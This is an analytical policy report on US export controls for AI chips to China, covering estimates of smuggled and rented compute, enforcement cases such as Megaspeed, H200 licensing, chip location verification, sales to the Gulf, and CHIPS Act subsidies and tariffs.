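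The three smuggling estimates support one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work. The estimates also depend on a few large cases. Of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro account for about 141,000 and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000. When US prosecutors made the Supermicro allegations public, ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

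The amount of restricted hardware reaching China is uncertain. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though dealers may advertise chips they do not yet have.

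Trade records provide more independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who hid the destination of their shipments from Malaysian customs would create such a gap, although some of it may come from countries recording trade differently. Still, together with the court cases, the gap makes it unlikely that smuggling was limited to suitcases and small dealers.

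Rented compute was probably larger still. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the 2.8 million it thinks Chinese companies could use in total. Chinese-made chips account for about 900,000. The largest part of the rented compute is a cluster for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models and got almost the same figure. This gives some support to the total, but not to the split between sources.

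*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, estimating that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud companies own and accounts for what American developers rent. The upper figure is the maximum possible, not a likely value.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Counting each B200 as about 2.5 H100s, that is 50 times the new limit of 12 million TPP. Many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so BIS will soon have to decide whether to let long contracts continue or to break them.

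Data delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle for Chinese companies that use foreign data centres for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is feasible because data must be sent back and forth, but the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can send instructions remotely. Kimi K3 is evidence that training abroad works, and Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained large models in South-East Asia.

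If these estimates are roughly right, the November 2026 rule targets the largest source of China's compute. That source is also the easiest to cut off, because a data centre can end a customer's access within minutes, while a smuggled chip keeps working in China for years.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in less than three years. The shipments contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 as the most Megaspeed could have diverted and says it may have diverted none. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

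The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. But the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. These were its first additions to the list in more than a year, The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported.

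Senators from both parties criticized the delay. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of ignoring repeated security warnings, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the listing had taken so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had checked its customer properly. Nvidia says it has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more American goods from anyone, but it cannot bring back chips that have already reached China. Investigators also have to trace thousands of identical components, often through countries whose governments have little reason to help. Meanwhile, a former employee or a new shell company can order more.

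BIS has few people for this work. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. More money for inspectors would be a cheap way to strengthen the controls, since one successful case could bring in over $200 million in penalties. The White House asked to increase the agency's budget to $313 million for 2026.

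### What a leaky control can still achieve

Smuggling on this scale prevents export controls from keeping every advanced chip out of China, but the controls can still make compute scarcer and more expensive there.

Smuggled chips typically sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, but mark-ups vary a lot. One dealer sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million, while another charged $230 million for $180 million worth. A developer paying double gets half as many chips for its money, and halving a developer's compute sets its models back by about two and a half months, based on Ho and colleagues' figures. That delay is modest for one developer, but across the country the higher price also means fewer experiments and fewer users.

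Workarounds also take time. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Their company had rented about 300 servers at a data centre in Malaysia. It had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and software, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. As Nvidia and its dealers tightened their audits, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead of its Singaporean one.

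Smuggled chips have other drawbacks. Nvidia will not repair them, which is a serious disadvantage in a cluster of thousands, where parts fail constantly. Buyers may also have to take whatever chip models a dealer can find.

There is also evidence that the controls did not have large effects. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests there was no severe shortage. The controls were newer then, and China still had access to the H20. Chinese developers have complained more about shortages since 2025, so the controls probably raised costs more once they covered the H20. Higher prices also make smuggling more profitable and give Chinese chipmakers a bigger market.

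### Checking where chips are

Congress is trying to make chip smuggling easier to detect. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, the same month the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

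The bill does not prescribe a method, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a leading candidate. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

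maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. Copying serial numbers would not work either, because the proof of identity comes from the chip itself.

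Nvidia's H100s already have the feature needed to prove their identity, and researchers have demonstrated the method on them. A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet, but the chip would then stop responding to checks, and BIS would know which buyer to question. CNAS recommends that BIS make periodic checks a condition of export licences, which would not need a new law. The chip industry has resisted the bill. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but the later indictments make that claim very hard to defend.

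The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their evidence. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The bill could help in cases like Supermicro's, where employees are often the only people who know where the servers are going.

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They are the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, the last of which would restrict chip sales to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, so all three are likely to become law.

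Location checks would help against smuggling but not against rental. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers that were actually in Thailand, so they would have passed. To catch that kind of use, BIS still has to rely on data centres to identify their customers and report them truthfully.

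## The case for selling chips abroad

The Trump administration has tightened the rules on smuggled and rented chips, but it also argues that some sales, even to China, help the United States to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026, the day the administration released its rule on remote access, President Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The argument has four steps:

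1. Programmers who build software for American chips tend to stay with them, because switching is slow and expensive.
2. Foreign sales help to pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
3. If American companies can't sell, their customers go to Huawei, which then gets the money and experience it needs to improve.
4. The United States should therefore sell chips a little older than its best ones and keep the newest for itself and its friends.

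Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the first step most bluntly in July 2025, when he said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built on them (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, stressed the third step, saying that renewed sales would weaken Huawei's efforts to win more of the world market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Trump likewise said that selling H200s would cut demand for Chinese chips (Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025).

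Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the fullest case for selling chips abroad in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who challenged nearly every step. Huang has long argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers building on American technology, while export controls push them toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, but in July it promised to grant licences for that chip and AMD's MI308. It had other reasons for this change besides the dependence argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in talks that also covered Chinese rare-earth minerals. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales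 of these chips in China.

Representative John Moolenaar objected that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could make at the time, especially in memory. Although the H20 is mainly an inference chip, Tencent had reportedly used it to train a large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

Chinese buyers bought few H20s after the reversal because their government discouraged the purchases. In December Trump offered to allow sales of a far better chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% fee. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Nvidia had wanted to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chips and that some US officials saw the H200 as a compromise.

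The US government collects the 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, pays the tariff, and then sends them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

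Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said the deal put America's competitive edge "up for sale", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). The deal also creates a diplomatic problem. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for shared security. Those governments may now wonder why their companies should lose sales while Nvidia gains them. Their help is especially important if the plan is to weaken Huawei, because taking its customers would work best alongside tighter limits on the machines its suppliers need.

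### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned Trump's announcement into a rule. It applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips exceed it.

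The exporter also has to show that the sale meets several conditions:

- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.
- The total exported to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received of the same chip for use at home.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
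- Cloud customers will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.
- An independent American laboratory will check the performance of a sample from every shipment.

The cap on volume is looser than it sounds because it counts all American purchases since the chip first went on sale. A chip that sold well in the United States in 2024 and 2025 therefore starts with a large allowance. Each model has its own cap, regardless of how much compute China already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that the same 50% cap would let China import far more compute if the administration later approved a better chip.

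The rule also treated Chinese companies more leniently at home than abroad. The bureau would give case-by-case review to an application to send H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai, but kept a presumption of denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. Shipments to China from other countries also faced a presumption of denial, so a seller who wanted case-by-case review had to bring the chips through the United States, where the government could test and tax them.

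### What the government approved and what arrived

In December 2025 two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department to disclose each H200 licence within 48 hours of approval. Congress did not publish detailed figures until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to release them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

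The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered H200s and MI325Xs. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that it had followed the January rule.

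That is possible because the rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List but not everyone on the Pentagon's list. At least one approved buyer, Alibaba, was not yet on the Pentagon's list during the period the figures cover. It was added in June 2026, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Phillips-Robins thinks the named buyer matters little compared with the total number of chips that arrive, since the US government will struggle to stop chips from changing hands inside China.

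That number seems small. Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, but by May it had reportedly delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress there had been "very few shipments". Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them, but didn't say why or for how long.

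Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. This figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, many times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the figure is too high.

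The table shows how much each quantity of chips would change the compute ratio if the United States started with ten times as much compute as China, China had the equivalent of two million H100s, and neither country added anything else. Every chip is counted as one H100.

| Quantity | Chips | US lead if all reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by May 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.7 to 1 |
| Approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | 6.9 to 1 |
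| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 2026, at an assumed $30,000 each | 80,000 | 9.6 to 1 |

The real effects would be smaller because American companies kept buying chips throughout, and some licensed chips would replace ones that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented. The approved sales were large enough to change the balance noticeably, but the known deliveries were too small to do so, in large part because of the Chinese government.

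### Why Beijing discouraged purchases

In September 2025, China's government ordered companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, according to Webull. Days after Trump's H200 announcement, buyers were reportedly going to have to explain why Chinese chips couldn't meet their needs. China was also considering up to $70 billion of support for its chip industry. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

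The Chinese government held back mainly to protect sales for Huawei and other Chinese designers, and to keep the country's AI companies from relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The US government had already done this with the H20, blocking sales in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later. When Lutnick said publicly that the goal was addiction, he gave Chinese officials another reason to refuse.

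Within a week of the H200 decision, Sacks admitted a problem with the plan to sell "lagging" chips and take market share from Huawei. "I think the Chinese government has figured that out," he said.

Beijing's resistance weakens the case for selling to China, because that case depends on customers choosing what to buy. The Chinese government can let in just enough Nvidia chips to relieve a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that China is using this approach to get by until its own chips are ready. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion". But Beijing's caution also suggests that the economic part of the theory is sound. Chinese officials would have less reason to block Nvidia's chips if they thought Huawei would do just as well with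 Nvidia in the market.

Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. So Sacks's September 2025 comment that China was "not desperate for our chips" describes the government better than the companies.

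### Whether buyers stay tied to American software

Nvidia's strongest hold on its customers is CUDA, the set of programming tools it has developed for its chips since 2007. A researcher typically describes a model in a general programming framework, which calls thousands of routines tuned for Nvidia's hardware. To move the model to another company's chip, engineers have to replace those routines and fix any replacements that run slowly or give wrong results. Customers will accept a somewhat worse or more expensive Nvidia chip to avoid that work.

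Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers now dominate electric vehicles. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He argued that drivers can change brands overnight, but people have kept using x86 and Arm processors for decades because so much software depends on those designs. He added that half the world's AI developers are in China.

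But large AI developers do switch chips. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work and that companies in poorer countries will use whatever runs well from the start. That is plausible, but it suggests that lock-in is weakest among large companies with plenty of engineers, which make up much of the Chinese market. ByteDance and Alibaba have the engineers to rewrite their software if they expect Washington to cut off their chips again.

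Exploiting a country's dependence also tends to end it. If Chinese developers rely on CUDA, the US government could one day threaten to withhold new chips, but each threat would give those developers a stronger reason to write software that also runs on Huawei's hardware, as DeepSeek is doing.

Chips weaker than the H200 may be enough to keep Chinese programmers on CUDA. According to CNA, Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Nvidia designed these cards to comply with US export rules, and they are less powerful than H200s but run the same software. If the goal is familiarity with American tools, weaker cards can achieve much of it with less compute per chip, though three million of them still provide a lot of compute in total.

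### Whether sales pay for the American lead

Fortune (2025) reported that Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has also valued China's market for data-centre chips at $50 billion a year. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200s could bring in about $10 billion a year if China accepted them. Revenue on that scale could pay for many engineers.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it doesn't currently need Chinese sales to stay ahead. Customers with headquarters in China brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer. That was about 8% of Nvidia's revenue of roughly $99 billion. Huang's "zero" presumably referred only to AI chips sold inside China, while the $7.9 billion covers all products and probably includes sales to Chinese companies' foreign data centres.

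Demand elsewhere also exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, selling a chip to China mostly means selling one fewer to somebody else, and adds little to the research budget.

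The argument will be stronger if the shortage ends. Nvidia would then have spare capacity, and Huawei could use profits from a protected home market to compete abroad. Nvidia might well fall behind if it lost China, the world's second-largest computing market, for a decade. This is more a reason to care about the Chinese market in the 2030s than to approve an order now, and it will matter only if Beijing is willing to let Nvidia back in.

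Huang also complained that the controls take a market away from chip companies for the benefit of AI developers. He thinks the United States should aim to lead in energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. He was right that export controls hurt some American companies. A government has to decide whether the security benefit is worth Nvidia's loss, which is small for now.

### Whether Nvidia would take Huawei's customers

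Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, but also that China would have plenty of compute without Nvidia. Patel asked him how both claims could be true. If Nvidia's chips are better and scarce, selling them gives China more compute. Huang answered that people take whatever they can get if they have no better choice.

Whether Nvidia's sales to China hurt Huawei depends on the size of China's chip shortage. Suppose Chinese buyers want 10 units of compute and Chinese makers can produce only 3. If Nvidia sells 4, the Chinese makers still sell all 3, and China has 7 units instead of 3. Nvidia takes business from them only if it sells more than 7, and by then China has all the compute it wants. Small sales therefore do Huawei little harm, and sales large enough to hurt it would eliminate much of the American lead in compute.

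Huawei might suffer sooner than this. The best engineers might choose Nvidia chips, so Huawei would learn less from its most demanding customers, and it might have to cut prices. But China's reported instructions to use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference limit this kind of damage. High prices on the unofficial market also suggest that China is still far from having enough chips.

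Phillips-Robins hoped that the administration would make a big announcement and then issue only a trickle of licences, as it had in the Middle East. A few hundred thousand H200s would help the Chinese companies that got them but leave the American lead largely intact. The Institute for Progress had estimated that, without limits, China would buy over two million in a year and the American lead would shrink from more than 10 to 1 to between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Two million chips would be enough to cut the lead to 5 to 1, but cutting it to 1.2 to 1 would take many more.

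The case for unrestricted sales was stronger in 2022 than it is now. China had wanted its own chip industry long before then, but its companies kept buying Nvidia's chips for as long as they could. The controls gave those companies a commercial need for Chinese chips. Huang says the controls accelerated China's chip industry, and Huawei's record sales are consistent with that, although state support also played a part. But lifting the controls doesn't undo their effect. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing limited imports and kept supporting Chinese chipmakers.

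### How the H200 compares with Chinese chips

Sacks called the H200 a lagging chip because Nvidia has better ones. Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025) reported that a group of Democratic senators called it "vastly more capable than anything China can make". Readers can check both descriptions against Huawei's chips using figures from Phillips-Robins and Tan and from Epoch AI.

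| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | About 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950, best version | About 8,000 | About 4,000 |

"Vastly" was an exaggeration in December 2025, when Huawei's best chip was the 910C. But Moolenaar argued that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards once the company had to rely on Chinese factories instead of TSMC, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He was right about TPP, since Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C.

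The Ascend 950's memory, however, is nearly as fast as the H200's, which helps with inference. It can also do about as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as the H200 does on 8-bit ones, and the H200 does not speed up below 8 bits. The two chips may therefore perform similarly on paper for a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, though Huawei's less mature software would probably still hold the Ascend back. According to Phillips-Robins, Huawei itself did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

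The critics are right that the H200 is better overall than anything China makes in volume, though the margin depends on the task. Huang replies that Chinese companies can use twice as many chips, since they have plenty of electricity. That would work for a single cluster, but doing it across the whole country would require China to make twice as many chips, and Huawei already can't make enough.

Huang said in the same interview that the United States had 100 times as much compute as any other country. The usual estimates put its lead over China closer to 10 to 1. If he were right, even a million H200s would hardly matter, so he and the critics disagree partly about the size of the lead, which he probably overstates.

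### Sales to other countries

The case for exports is stronger for countries other than China, because most of their governments have no plan to replace Nvidia. Sacks said in 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Huang worries that Chinese developers, whose open models are popular around the world, will tune those models for Huawei's chips. Customers in India, Africa or the Middle East would then get the best performance from these free models on Chinese hardware.

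Patel doubted that tuning could make up for Huawei's older manufacturing technology, because buyers abroad would compare its chips with Nvidia's latest. Huawei also seems unlikely to be able to supply the world soon, since it can't meet demand at home. Still, a country that builds its first large data centres around one company's chips may stay with them for years, so the US government has some reason to act before Huawei has chips to spare.

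In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can help with finance. Competitors will find it harder to win over a buyer that takes the whole package than one that buys only chips, but that buyer also has more reason to worry about depending on the United States.

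The biggest deals have been in the Gulf, which has cheap energy and governments willing to spend heavily. During a visit in May 2025, Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of advanced Nvidia chips. The first approvals came six months later and covered just 35,000 chips, Phillips-Robins reports. Lutnick had reportedly held out for the investments the Emirates had promised to make in the United States, and security concerns also caused delay.

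The Emirates have since gained a favoured status. Under changes that BIS made in July 2026, most shipments of advanced chips there still need a licence, but the bureau presumes approval, as The Legal 500 explains. Shipments need no licence if the company receiving the chips and everyone who will use them are on an approved list. The November rule left this status in place, but Emirati data centres must still observe the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies.

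Opponents of such deals think large clusters abroad weaken American control over compute. The 500,000 chips a year discussed for the Emirates would equal about 1.25 million H100s, counting each chip as 2.5 H100s. That is more than half of China's total at the end of 2025. American officials can threaten to stop future deliveries, but they can't easily recover chips from another country or inspect its data centres without permission. Chips outside China can also serve Chinese developers, as with ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia and Moonshot's reported use of servers in Thailand.

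How much control the United States keeps over chips sold abroad depends heavily on who operates the data centre. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi has to obey US law and can cut off a customer at once, whereas a local company answers first to its own government. Keeping the chips in the United States would be safer still, but a shortage of electricity there may leave some of them idle. American-run data centres in the Gulf could therefore add to the compute available to the United States and its partners, provided the operators know who their customers are.

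The November rule's exemption for American companies favours this approach in South-East Asia and Brazil. But it works against the export programme, which might otherwise win local data-centre operators there as customers.

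## Subsidies and self-sufficiency

Licences and exemptions affect who can buy AI chips, but not where the chips are made. American companies still get most of theirs from Taiwan, and Chinese companies still depend on foreign memory chips and chipmaking machines. The American and Chinese governments therefore pay companies to make chips at home, even when a foreign factory could supply them for less.

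Governments subsidize domestic chip production mainly as insurance against losing foreign supply. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on chips and could make a quarter of them at home for 15% more, an extra $3.75 billion a year. Suppose losing all foreign supply would cost its economy $500 billion, and the home factories would prevent a quarter of that loss. The factories are then worth the money if the chance of a cut-off is above 3% a year. Few companies would pay the premium themselves, since competitors buying cheaper foreign chips could undercut them until a cut-off happened.

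Governments also worry that a country that leaves chipmaking will struggle to get back in. The US share of world capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Engineers learn to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by running a factory for years, and they find other jobs if the factory closes. Factories also bring benefits their owners can't charge for, such as trained workers and suppliers that other companies can use. These reasons match the dependency, cumulative and infrastructure logics Ding and Dafoe described.

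These arguments support different subsidies, though. If the aim is insurance, a Taiwanese company's factory in Arizona is enough. Preserving American expertise means helping Intel, the only American company that still develops the most advanced processes for making processors. The wider benefits come largely from research and training. The US government has promised money for all of these but has delivered it very unevenly.

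### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25% tax credit for chipmaking investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The credit gets less attention than the grants but is probably worth more. A company that spends $20 billion on a factory could claim $7 billion if all the costs qualified. By comparison, TSMC's grants and loans come to less than 5% of what it now plans to invest in the United States. Only factories whose construction begins before 31 December 2026 qualify for the credit.

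Companies that take the grants may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the government can take back the whole award if they do. The restriction matters most to Samsung and SK hynix, which run some of their biggest memory plants in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department had paid out much less, because most companies get the money only as they reach agreed milestones. Of the $13.1 billion paid by April, Intel had received $7.9 billion under special terms, and the other companies had received about $5.2 billion. They had completed 24 milestones and were still working on 125, nine of them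 behind schedule.

The table shows the largest awards, including loans, and what has happened to some of the factories.

| Company | Award | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Second Arizona factory: planned for 2026, put back to 2028, then brought forward to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Ohio factory: put back from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | First New York factory: put back from 2028 to 2030 |
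| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas factory: missed its original 2024 start |

The subsidy programme itself caused some of the delay. The department announced its first final award two years after the Act passed, and several companies held back while they waited. TSMC also could not find enough workers in Arizona who could install the equipment, Intel lacked customers, and Micron had to plan for the loss of more than 200 acres of wetland. But a working paper cited by Congressional Research Service analysts found that chipmakers were hiring in anticipation of subsidies from June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. TSMC later sped up its second factory because of demand for AI chips, so demand may now matter more than grants.

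TSMC's first Arizona factory has made advanced chips since late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell chips made there. Lisa Su of AMD said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. That is a fairly low premium for insurance against disruption in Taiwan, but in 2025 the processors still had to go there for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor has delayed production at its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. If Taiwan's factories stopped before then, American companies would have some new processors but little capacity to package them with memory.

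The research programme has gone worse. The Commerce Department cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, most of it meant for Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national semiconductor research centre. The department said the government had created Natcast illegally. By mid-July 2026 the department had spent $507 million, about 5% of the $11 billion. Its new awards include $150 million for xLight, which is developing another light source for EUV lithography, and $500 million for SandboxAQ to search for chipmaking materials with AI. These awards could turn out well, but GAO auditors found no detailed plan for the shared laboratories and training that Congress had ordered.

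### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to give Intel $8.9 billion it had already awarded, in return for 9.9% of the company. About $5.7 billion of this was the unpaid part of Intel's factory award, and the rest came from a Defense Department programme for secure chips. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling control of that business.

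The shares give taxpayers part of any profit, but to get them the government gave up its power to withhold money if Intel delays or cancels construction. It dropped Intel's remaining construction milestones and declared all six of the company's projects complete, because Intel had already spent as much as the award on eligible costs. The Ohio factory won't open until 2030 at the earliest, and Intel has warned that it might cancel the project if it can't find customers.

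The Commerce Department has since taken shares in smaller companies too. USA Rare Earth, for example, received $277 million and gave the government shares of equal value. Such a deal helps a company that can't raise money elsewhere, but unlike a grant or tax credit, it doesn't make American production cheaper. It also gives the government a financial interest in some of the companies whose imports it taxes and whose exports it licenses. Some analysts worry about favouritism, while others see Intel as a possible national champion.

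### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

In December 2025 the Commerce Department concluded that chip imports threatened national security because defence systems and critical industries relied on them. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the president to restrict imports after such a finding. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026).

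But American AI developers need those chips. A 25% tariff would add $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 chip and slow the construction of data centres. The government therefore exempted chips for American data centres (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The tariff still applies to chips that pass through the country, such as Nvidia's H200s on their way to China, but it does little to encourage companies to build factories in the United States.

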